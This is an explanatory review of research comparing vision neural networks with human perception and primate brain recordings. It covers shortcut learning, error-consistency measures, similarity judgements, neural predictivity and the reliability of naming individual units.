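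*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks trained on COVID-19 X-rays that learned which institution a picture came from instead of signs of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated such systems in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). According to a summary in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, they used explanation methods and image-generating networks to look for the cues these systems used, and found that high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts in many cases.

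The story of the network that seemed to detect tanks comes in several versions. In Fraser's (1998) version, the military wanted a network to find tanks hidden behind trees, but its answers on a new set of photographs were random. Eventually someone noticed that in the original 200 photographs, every picture with a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every picture without one on a sunny day, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Fraser adds that the story might be apocryphal.

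Nobody has found a documented original of the tank story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, along with two anecdotes from the 1960s, and they contradict one another. *Detecting Tanks* considers a widely used collection of tank pictures as a possible source, but rules it out because the story was already in print in 1992. The 1992 version calls the story a "legend".

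Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist, believed that the tank story came from him. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks, and suggesting afterward that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. In his account, the tanks were in the sunny picture. A comment from the audience isn't an experimental result, so the story illustrates shortcuts but, unlike the X-ray studies, provides no evidence for them.

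### Telling a real signal from an accident

Whether people can see a pattern is a poor test of whether it's accidental, since they can easily see accidental cues such as drains and clouds but can't see what lets a network predict sex from a retinal image. A better test is to try the network on data from somewhere else. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* applied this test to predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex generalized to other institutions, but predictions of race were less accurate and didn't generalize well. The network seemed to be predicting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. Race prediction from chest X-rays, by contrast, passed this test.

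A model that relies on an accidental pattern can also pass a test at a new hospital if the pattern occurs there too. Doctors at most hospitals put drains in patients with collapsed lungs, so a model that detects the drains instead of the collapsed lungs would do well at a new hospital. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because a different scanner can hide a real signal.

Researchers can reduce both problems by controlling how they collect the pictures. They could photograph the same field with and without a tank in the same weather, or X-ray patients of similar age and health using the same machine, view and settings. Gichoya and colleagues did part of this by training networks on pictures from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment, and the networks still predicted race well. However, staff at one hospital may X-ray some patients differently, such as those too ill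 to stand.

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a suspected cue is to change that cue and leave everything else alone. An experimenter could move the lettering from one hospital's X-ray to another's, or edit out a chest drain. If the score changes with the lettering while the lungs stay the same, the network is using the lettering. If the score doesn't change, the network may still use the lettering when other cues are missing.

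This is harder when nobody knows what the signal is, but researchers can still test proposed explanations. Sutariya and Petersen's experiment is relevant to the explanation that networks use shades of grey. They evened out the contrast within small tiles of each X-ray, which changes how many pixels have each shade, and then trained new diagnostic networks. On X-rays from the other hospital, the AUC for race was 0.624, compared with 0.623 without the adjustment. The adjustment was mild and may not have removed all the differences in shade, but the result suggests that the overall shades of grey aren't the only source of the signal.

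## Comparing errors, similarity judgements and brain responses

Researchers can also look for differences between people and networks without a particular cue in mind, by showing both the same pictures and comparing more than their accuracy. A network that sees as people do should have trouble with the same pictures, make the same mistakes on them and rate the same objects as similar. Its responses to the pictures might also resemble a brain's.

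### Mistakes on the same pictures

Suppose a person and a network each name 90 pictures out of 100 correctly. They may have missed the same ten pictures or twenty different ones, and the two scores look identical either way. Error consistency measures how often two viewers are right and wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

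Agreement here means that both viewers are right or both are wrong, whatever wrong answer they give. Two unrelated viewers who are each 90% accurate would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, their error consistency is

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

This means they share three of their ten mistakes, where chance would produce one. The value would be 1 if they shared all ten and about −0.11 if they shared none.

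*Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) discusses two awkward properties of error consistency, one of which is that it depends on accuracy. If one viewer is right on 90% of the pictures and another on 70%, they can agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on at most 80%. They would agree on 66% if their errors were independent, so their error consistency can't exceed (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. Klein and colleagues aren't sure this is a fault, since two viewers with such different scores are less alike.

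The measure also becomes unstable when viewers make few mistakes. In one example, two viewers are both right on 96 pictures and both wrong on one, and only one of them is right on each of two others, which gives a value of 0.49. Adding one more picture that both get wrong raises it to 0.66. Experimenters therefore add noise or blur until people and networks make enough mistakes to compare, and the results may not carry over to clear photographs.

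In the best-known comparison of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues (2021) found that people tend to make mistakes on the same pictures as one another, and so do networks, but the two groups make mistakes on different pictures. People are still far from perfectly consistent with each other. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) give the consistency between people in that work as about 0.39, so a network that reached 0.39 would be as consistent with people as people are with one another.

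Networks could still be good models of vision if the gap comes from what people do after a first look. Most networks pass information only forwards, whereas the human brain also sends signals back and draws on memory. If networks imitate the first fraction of a second of human vision well, people who have only that long to process an image should make mistakes more like those of networks.

Klein and colleagues tested this by showing pictures for 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise that limits further processing. Viewers usually had 0.8 seconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen. The researchers had first removed ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, because people in an earlier experiment had got 788 clear pictures wrong and at least 74 of those had a labelling problem. When people saw a picture for only 17 milliseconds, they were right about 40% of the time,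 compared with 12.5% for guessing.

If the hypothesis were right, error consistency between people and the ten networks should have peaked at one of the shorter viewing times. It never rose above 0.4, the value known from earlier experiments with longer viewing. Klein and colleagues conclude that the difference arises early in visual processing. Slow deliberation now looks like a poor explanation, although the noise can't rule out all feedback within the brain and only the noisy and blurred pictures gave usable values.

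### Which wrong answer, and in which direction

Error consistency treats a cat called "dog" and a cat called "aeroplane" as the same mistake. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measured how often two viewers gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The two measures can give different results. When pictures had very little contrast, people were highly consistent in which ones they got wrong, but they rarely gave the same wrong answer.

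Xu and colleagues also changed how such tests group the pictures. A blur setting of 5 can't be compared directly with a noise setting of 0.2, so they grouped the pictures by how difficult people found them. For each of 65 conditions, they calculated how far people's accuracy dropped from its level on undistorted pictures, in units of the normal variation between viewers. The conditions fell into four groups. People did no better than chance in the hardest group, and they left it out of the comparison because no model can be expected to match random mistakes.

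They then divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. Vision-language models scored well under both moderate and severe distortion. Convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted pictures. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell to nearly zero for strong blur and noise. No network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

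The ranking of network designs is less certain than the gap between networks and people. Only four people saw each condition, the networks differ in training as well as design, and the group of transformers includes EfficientNet, which is convolutional. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell whether design or training is responsible for the ranking.

Viewers can also confuse two categories unequally, mistaking bears for dogs more often than dogs for bears. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) measured this asymmetry for all 120 pairs of 16 categories. For each pair, they took the difference between the two rates of confusion. If a network calls 20% of bears "dog" and 6% of dogs "bear", the difference is 0.14. They counted the pairs that showed any difference and averaged the size of the difference over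 those pairs.

| Viewer | Pairs with a one-sided confusion | Average difference in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 0.042 |
| All networks together | 54% | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 50% | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 58% | 0.025 |

People have many slight biases towards particular categories, while networks have fewer but much stronger ones. The category that networks chose in most of their errors changed from one distortion to another, and it changed more often than it did for people. Networks therefore don't have a single default answer for all unclear images.

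Training on distorted pictures made the confusions weaker but didn't spread them out. In the last two rows, the score for overall one-sidedness no longer differed significantly from the human score, but the pattern behind it still did. A network can also rank as human-like on error consistency while its pattern of confusions differs from people's. Caglar and colleagues looked at the networks, including CLIP, that a standard benchmark ranks as most human-like on that measure. They found one-sided confusions in about 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people on the same pooled data.

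The count of pairs may be misleading, because a single extra mistake in one direction is enough to include a pair, so the count rises with the number of answers. Caglar and colleagues give this as the reason the count is lower for individual people than for people pooled together. The size of the differences is better evidence. The average difference was between 0.024 and 0.043 for every individual, compared with 0.121 to 0.154 for the standard networks and those trained on a range of distortions.

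Caglar and colleagues also wanted to show that the pattern of confusions predicts how well a viewer copes as image quality declines. In the real data, accuracy explained most of that relationship. Their evidence that the pattern has an effect independent of accuracy comes mainly from simulated viewers.

### Choosing the odd one out

Naming tasks limit viewers to the experimenter's categories. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least, without having to name anything or say what "similar" means. The choice marks the other two pictures as the most similar pair.

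Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, use a set of such choices from a project called THINGS, in which 12,340 people made about 4.7 million choices among pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. These choices cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects. To fill in the rest, researchers fitted a model that describes each object with 66 numbers and predicts people's choices from those numbers. The model estimates the similarity of every pair of objects.

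Experimenters can run the same test on a network without using its labels. They compare its internal responses to the three pictures, find the closest pair and count the remaining picture as the network's choice. Mehta and Bonner instead used what neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. They calculated how different a network's responses were for every pair of objects, did the same with the human data, and checked whether the two resulting tables ranked the pairs in a similar order.

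Human similarity judgements aren't purely visual. Someone may group a hammer with a nail because people use them together, even though they look different. A network's grouping may differ because it hasn't learned this connection, rather than because it represents the objects' appearance differently. A network trained on captions may match the human grouping because it learned the connection from text.

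### Teaching networks what people find similar or important

Similarity judgements can also serve as training data. Muttenthaler and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that networks don't capture all the levels at which people group things, from closely related animals up to animals in general. The researchers trained one network to imitate human judgements, then used it as a teacher to adjust several others. The adjusted networks matched people better on a range of similarity tasks and generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of picture. However, they learned mostly from the teacher's imitation of people, so they could have picked up its mistakes. Networks that group things as people do may also still use different cues to recognise them.

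Mehta and Bonner got a similar kind of improvement without training on human similarity judgements. They found the three directions in which a trained network's internal responses to the ImageNet pictures varied most, and split the pictures in half along each, giving eight broad groups. They then trained new networks from scratch to name only a picture's group. This label carries three bits of information, compared with about ten for one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

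A simple convolutional network trained on eight groups derived from CLIP matched human similarity judgements better than the same design trained on all 1,000 categories. It also beat every ready-made network tested, including CLIP itself. Training on about 10,000 pictures with broad labels was enough to beat the 1,000-category version trained on the full set. Groups based on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness, didn't help.

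Because CLIP's knowledge of human language might have influenced the labels, Mehta and Bonner also made eight groups by hand, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, large or small, and found indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these groups did slightly worse than those trained on the CLIP groups, but were still better than the 1,000-category network at matching human similarity judgements. The improvement therefore need not have come from CLIP, though the handmade labels also reflect people's ideas about objects.

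The result probably depends as much on the test as on the networks. When the objects range from gorillas to engines to asparagus, most of the similarity between them depends on broad distinctions such as animal, food and vehicle. A network trained only on those distinctions has an obvious advantage. Mehta and Bonner report that the advantage holds in all ten groups of objects they checked. But each object's score is based on its similarity to all the other objects, not just those in its own group, so a network could do well by separating animals from tools without agreeing with people about which animals are alike. A network trained only on broad distinctions would also be useless for telling dog breeds apart, and Mehta and Bonner accept that fine distinctions need further training.

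In 2022, Fel and colleagues used ClickMe, a dataset for which people had clicked on the parts of ImageNet pictures that they found informative for recognising the object. They found that as networks had become more accurate, the regions they relied on had moved further from the ones people chose. They then added a training penalty for disagreeing with people's choices, which improved both agreement and accuracy.

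A better match between maps is weaker evidence than it looks. Dembinsky and colleagues found that tidier heatmaps barely reduced their networks' dependence on a misleading cue. A click also records what a person believes was informative, and people don't fully know how they recognise things.

Chang Ortega and colleagues changed the goal of training and used human data only for the tests. A generative model learns how likely pictures are to occur, whatever their label. A classifier can learn this too if the sum of its exponentiated scores is used to represent how probable a picture is. Adding 1 to every score then makes the picture about 2.7 times as probable but leaves the category probabilities unchanged. One network can therefore learn both tasks, and a single number sets the balance between them, from 0 for labels only to 1 for pictures only.

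They trained networks with 11 settings of this number and compared them with people on six tests. On every test, a mixture matched people best. The best setting was about 0.3 for agreement with the ClickMe maps, 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about tiny photographs, and around 0.5 or 0.6 for the other four tests, which included error consistency and judgements of how glossy a surface looks.

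When Chang Ortega and colleagues compared networks of the same design, a pure classifier predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a pure generative model. An earlier study had found the opposite, but its two networks also differed in design. An even mixture of the two approaches predicted the judgements better than either network from the earlier study.

The mixtures beat the purely generative network, which isn't surprising on the tests that call for categories, because that network never learns to name anything. They also beat the pure classifier on all six tests, which is more informative. They still had lower error consistency with people than large image generators trained on far more data. The best balance also changed from test to test, so no single setting made a network most human-like overall.

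The methods are hard to rank because each team measured success differently. Broad labels improved similarity judgements, click maps improved agreement about regions, and mixed training improved several scores by varying amounts. Klein and colleagues note that networks' rankings on different measures of similarity to the brain and to behaviour aren't closely related. A gain on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a gain on the others, which need to be tested separately.

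### Predicting neurons from a network

The strongest argument that networks resemble human vision internally comes from recordings of brain activity, mostly in macaque monkeys. Researchers concentrate on the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, a region near the end of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. The usual test is forward prediction, from network to neurons:

1. They show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, and record the responses of neurons in one and units in the other.
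2. Using some of the pictures, they look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces each neuron's responses.
3. They use the same weights to predict how the neuron responds to the remaining pictures.
4. They square the correlation between predicted and actual responses to get the share of the neuron's variation that the network explains, after correcting for noise in the recordings.

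The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes the psychologist Katharina Dobs as saying that these were the first models able to predict neural responses at all. It also points out that the weighted sum is a separate model that researchers have to fit to the brain data. With thousands of units in a layer to combine, a good prediction shows that the network contains the information needed to imitate a neuron, but not that any single unit behaves like one.

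Klein and colleagues repeat a comparison from earlier critics of this method, who pointed out that a digital watch predicts the time on an analogue watch very well without sharing any of its workings.

Mehta and Bonner's results also suggest caution. In the macaque's first visual area, an untrained network matched the brain better than any trained one. Sliding filters across a picture apparently produces some resemblance even without training. In IT, where training does matter, their eight-group networks matched the brain at least as well as the 1,000-category network, so a good match doesn't require learning anything like the full range of human labels.

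An apparent match between network units and brain areas can also be misleading. People have brain areas that respond especially strongly to faces, bodies or places, and networks have units that do the same. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, researchers predicted responses in those brain areas with these units removed, and with these units alone. They concluded that the units are neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

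Networks that predict equally well can still differ in ways the prediction score doesn't show. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that several leading networks looked equally good until researchers used them to design pictures to push a neuron's firing to a chosen level. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, summarised in Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), recommends the related approach of choosing pictures on which rival models disagree most. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures for their human viewers this way.

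### Predicting a network from neurons

If a network works like the brain, neurons should also predict its units. But a network can predict neurons well even when they predict its units poorly. Suppose a network has four units, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which vary independently and by the same amount, and a neuron's response is *a* + *b*. The network predicts the neuron perfectly, but the neuron's response explains only half the variation in *a*, half in *b*, and none in *c* or *d*, an average of 25%.

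Muzellec and Kar ran this reverse test in *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of ten things, such as a bear, a chair and a face, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other renderings. Networks that explained about half of the variation in IT neurons often contained units that the neurons predicted poorly. When the researchers predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the predictions were about equally accurate in both directions.

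They call the units that neurons predict well "common" and the others "unique". The common units are more closely related to behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a conference abstract that uses recordings from 288 sites in two macaques, also links the best-predicted units to the choices that people and monkeys make. Separating the units in this way is more useful than giving the whole network a single score, because it identifies which units are more likely to share something with primate vision.

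Some popular ways of improving networks may produce more unique units. Dodaro (2026), a write-up in *CIAN Seminars* of a talk by Muzellec, reports that larger networks and training on a single task improved forward prediction but worsened reverse prediction, while training on several meaningful tasks improved both. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compares 162 networks with each other. Those whose internal dimensions recurred in many other networks also predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. This fits the earlier finding that many of the pictures people can't recognise reflect quirks of one network.

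The reverse test also clarifies what would count as success. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends mapping in both directions, as researchers would when comparing two animals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) would accept a network as brain-like only if its internal responses differed from a brain's by no more than individuals' brain responses differ from each other, and if its behaviour also passed. By that standard, the unique units are evidence against current networks being brain-like, since comparisons between monkeys apparently don't show the same asymmetry.

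### Units without a known counterpart

Kar says the results suggest that networks solve visual tasks partly by strategies that the brain may not use. The caution is warranted, because the brain could have a counterpart to a unit even if the recorded neurons can't predict that unit's responses. Electrodes at a few hundred sites record a tiny share of the neurons in IT, so the counterpart could be among the neurons they miss or in another region. The brain could also carry the unit's information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

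The comparison between monkeys partly answers this objection, since sparse recordings alone didn't make that relationship one-sided. But the recordings from both monkeys were sparse, whereas researchers can read every unit in a network. Unless they match the number of units to the number of neurons, they have far more units for predicting neurons than neurons for predicting units.

How well brain responses predict a network's activity also depends on how concentrated the variation in that activity is. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained versions of one network with a penalty that concentrated the variation in a layer's responses into fewer directions. The share of the units' variation that 168 recording sites could predict rose from 12% to 29%, although no version was trained on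 brain data. Predictions kept improving even when the variation was more concentrated than earlier researchers had measured in visual cortex. A layer whose responses vary in fewer independent ways is presumably easier to predict, even if it doesn't process images as a brain does.

The change also made forward prediction worse. Kostousov and colleagues combine the two directions, *F* for forward and *R* for reverse, into one score, 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), which rose from about 20% to 31%. These figures imply that forward prediction fell from about half or more to about a third. They call the reduction modest, but it seems to account for at least as much of the narrowing of the gap as the improvement in reverse prediction does. They tested one design, one layer and one set of recordings.

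How well networks predict a monkey's neurons may also depend on what the monkey is doing. Most recordings come from animals that are only looking at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared this with recordings from two macaques that had to tell objects apart, using the same 1,320 pictures and 38 networks. The networks predicted the neurons less well during the task. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the networks had been trained to recognise objects.

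None of these recordings shows what a unit detects. The recorded neurons could fail to predict the responses of a unit that detects something any viewer would recognise, or accurately predict those of a unit that detects a texture nobody has a name for.

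## Judging by eye what an internal unit detects

A name such as "cat-face detector" usually comes from a person who looked at the pictures that activate a unit most and decided what they have in common. In a convolutional network, such a unit is usually one filter, which responds at every position in a picture. Researchers often average those responses to get a single number for the picture.

### Three ways to find a name

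The quickest way to judge what a unit detects is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, sort them by the unit's response and look at the top ten. This can mislead even when all ten show the same thing. For example, a unit might respond to 50,000 photographs as follows.

| Content | Pictures | Response to each | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rugs, coats and other furry things | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
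| Everything else | 44,900 | 0 | 0 |

The ten pictures that activate the unit most strongly all show dogs, and so do the top hundred. But dogs make up only 2% of the pictures that activate the unit and produce 17% of its total response. Later layers receive the weak responses too, so the name "dog detector" leaves out most of what the unit passes on. If dogs rank highest because they show the most fur, "fur detector" may be a better name, but nobody could tell that from the top ten pictures.

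Another way is to compare the unit with regions that people marked in advance. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of pictures called Broden, in which people had marked colours, textures, materials, scenes, parts and objects. They counted a unit as active wherever its response exceeded a threshold, then calculated its overlap with each concept across the whole collection:

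overlap = (area where the unit is active and the concept is marked) / (area where at least one of the two is true)

If a unit is active on 40,000 pixels, people marked dogs on 60,000, and 20,000 pixels are in both sets, the overlap is 20,000 of the 80,000 pixels in at least one set, or 25%. The unit is named after the concept with the largest overlap.

Comparing a unit's responses with regions that people have marked in images is less subjective than looking at ten pictures, but the result depends on the collection of marked images. A unit gets a low score if it detects something nobody marked, and it gets only one name even if it detects several things. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method because the marked regions and unit responses overlap by only about 30%, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. For two regions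 of equal size, an overlap of 30% means that less than half of each lies inside the other. The paper also notes that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the unit to recognise the concept. To find out, researchers would have to remove the unit and see what changes.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared individual units with random mixtures of them that carry the same information. The mixtures matched human concepts less well, so the individual units' matches are not just a result of searching through enough units.

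Feature visualisation makes a new picture instead of searching for an existing one. It starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's response, much as an attacker adjusts them to increase the network's error. Without restrictions, the result tends to look like noise too. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps, or add other restrictions that make it look more natural.

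Olah and colleagues value these synthetic pictures because everything in them is there to increase the unit's response, whereas a photograph of a dog may also contain a lawn and a lead. For the unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, the pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that the unit responds to several unrelated things rather than to a subtle property they share. However, a synthetic picture shows only what produces the most extreme responses, and it looks recognisable partly because of restrictions that people added.

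### The case for curve detectors

The best evidence that a unit can be accurately named for what it detects comes from ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Each responds to curved lines and edges that face a particular direction, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for calling them curve detectors, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues carried out many of the tests in detail in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

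- Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed it to produce different kinds of picture.
- Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated pictures, without seeing how one of the units had responded to them. The strongest responses came from the curves, and weaker ones from the imperfect curves.
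- Simple drawings of curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The direction of the curve mattered a great deal, but its colour and brightness hardly did. Drawings of angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the next unit's response rose. A graph of response against angle, called a tuning curve, has one hump for each unit, and together the humps cover nearly every direction.
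- The weights that connect a curve detector to simpler curve detectors in the layer before are strongly positive along the shape of a curve.
- Later units that rely on the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
- The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to detect curves in the same way. *Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that its responses to drawn curves approximate those of the real units over a range of sizes and directions.

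Many of the top photographs for the unit that Cammarata studied most closely show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs could have called it a clock detector. But a drawing of a single arc also excites the unit strongly, so the unit is responding to the curve.

This unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and most of its responses are weak. Weighted by the size of the response, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its activity, far more than the 17% for dogs in the invented example. The other 45% may not be a second function, because the labels may have missed some curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether some faint curves were real. The researchers then visualised what had excited the unit in each picture and found faint curves that weren't in the labels, which suggests that the unit was sometimes more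 accurate than the person. However, the visualisation draws on line and curve detectors in the previous layer, so it might show a curve where the picture contains almost no trace of one.

Barely perceptible changes to the direction or curvature of a drawn line could shift the unit's response by several standard deviations, so the name "curve detector" describes how the unit behaves on ordinary pictures but not on pictures designed to disrupt it.

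I find the drawings and the hand-built network the most convincing of the seven checks, since neither relies on a viewer to judge what a set of photographs has in common. But curves are unusually easy to test. The experimenter mostly needs to vary just direction and curvature, and the units are close enough to the pixels for researchers to trace their inputs. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a supposed dog-head detector with dog heads drawn from a 3D model, but admit that some of the other checks take a lot of work for such units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and spent months. They still think that a synthetic picture and some top photographs are usually enough to understand what a family of units mainly does.

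### Can people predict a unit's response?

Someone who understands a unit from its pictures should be able to predict which new pictures will excite it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People saw nine pictures that strongly excited a unit and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit more.

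With synthetic pictures as the examples, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. The gap was larger in a second experiment, where 23 people scored 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one example that strongly excited the unit, they scored 64% with a synthetic picture and 73% with a photograph.

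People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it. Units that the inventors of the method had chosen as especially clear were only slightly easier to judge than units chosen at random, and the difference could have been due to chance. The well-known published examples therefore don't seem to have given a badly distorted impression of how clear units usually are. Still, Borowski and colleagues admit they were often surprised that participants found the right answer at all.

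The earlier experiment made the task as easy as possible by taking the two new photographs from the opposite extremes of the unit's responses. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated this easy version on nine networks and then made it harder. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units, but only 76,000 passed their quality checks.

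The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. People scored around 80% when the examples were photographs, whichever network the units came from. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Units were no easier to understand in networks that were more accurate or whose mistakes resembled people's.

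Adversarial training made the synthetic pictures more useful, which fits the earlier finding that it makes gradients look more like objects. But photographs were still far more helpful, even for the adversarially trained network.

For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then chose new photographs that produced slightly less extreme responses, around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to guessing with synthetic pictures. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers used only photographs as examples. In the invented example, the 99th percentile of 50,000 pictures is about the 500th from the top, where the unit is responding to rugs, so someone who had learned "dog" from the top nine could only guess.

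Zimmermann and colleagues defend the fairness of teaching people with extreme examples and testing them on milder ones. They argue that the units' responses tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top that would suggest a different kind of behaviour there. What a unit detects could still change gradually, for example from dogs to rugs, as its responses get weaker. In that case the name "dog" would be wrong for the milder responses, and the harder test is meant to find this out.

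A correct choice doesn't prove that a participant understood the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a trial in which the pictures that excite the unit least show corn. If one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can pick the other by elimination, without any idea of what the unit detects. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly exciting examples with pictures that carry little or no information about the unit. If the task measured only understanding, participants would then have to guess and would score about 50%, so any score well above that must come from elimination.

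### Pictures that don't reflect normal behaviour

A clear synthetic picture could have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

They started with two existing units, one for feathers (*F*) and one for doughnuts (*D*), and trained a small classifier to tell photographs from synthetic pictures. Its output *E* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. With a very large constant *k*, and negative results replaced by zero, the new unit's response amounts to

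max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

For a photograph, the first term is zero and the second equals *F*, so the unit responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and the first equals *D*, so the image comes to look more like a doughnut. The classifier is right 99.49% of the time because feature visualisation starts from noise and its images don't look like photographs at any step.

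Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit, and could make each unit's visualisation show another unit's visualisation or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a different method to give all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 almost the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Nobody expects ordinary networks to contain a doughnut circuit, but Geirhos and colleagues also found a more worrying problem in networks they had not altered. If a synthetic "cat" picture shows what a network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. The researchers compared the two layer by layer and found that the network processed them largely along different paths. They also proved that nobody can guarantee the reliability of feature visualisation without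 already knowing a good deal about the network.

They don't conclude that the method is useless. Their comparison can serve as a routine check, since anyone who has made a synthetic picture can run it through the network alongside some photographs. The result weakens only one of the seven arguments for the curve detectors, the one based on synthetic pictures.

Making visualisations easier to recognise won't make them reliable. *VITAL* (2025) introduced a newer method and tested it with 58 people, who among other tasks described synthetic pictures in a word or short phrase. Their descriptions scored more than 0.2 higher in median similarity than those for an earlier method. This shows that people can read the pictures better, but not whether the unit treats photographs the same way.

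### An "animal" dimension that responds to cages

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found a name that passed several checks but was partly wrong. They used the odd-one-out task to describe people and a network, VGG-16, in the same terms. They took existing human choices from the THINGS project and computed 20 million choices for the network from the 4,096 units in the layer just before the scores. The network's choices were based on 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

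To predict the choices, they then fitted a list of numbers to each object, one for each dimension. No value could be negative, and most had to be close to zero, which encourages each dimension to stand for one property. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions captured 84% of the variation in its similarities between pictures.

Most of the dimensions looked meaningful. Twelve people looked at the pictures with the highest values on each of the network's dimensions and suggested labels such as "food", "technology", "round", "green" and "stringy". Two experts rated whether each dimension was about meaning, appearance or both. They found six of the network's 70 dimensions unclear, compared with five of the 68 human ones. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, whereas more of the network's were about appearance or both.

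To test the names, Mahner and colleagues first needed a way to calculate a dimension's value for any new picture. They fitted a weighted sum of the layer's units, which explained more than 75% of the variation in every dimension. They then ran three checks:

1. They made heatmaps of the regions that raised a dimension's value, and these covered the parts of the picture that fitted the name.
2. They had an image generator produce pictures with the highest possible value on a dimension, and these also showed what the name led them to expect.
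3. They changed the colour, shape or background of pictures and measured the effect. The dimensions that seemed to represent the changed property mostly rose or fell as predicted.

Most researchers would probably have accepted the names at this point. Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension most strongly correlated with it, then looked for pictures that scored high on one and low on the other.

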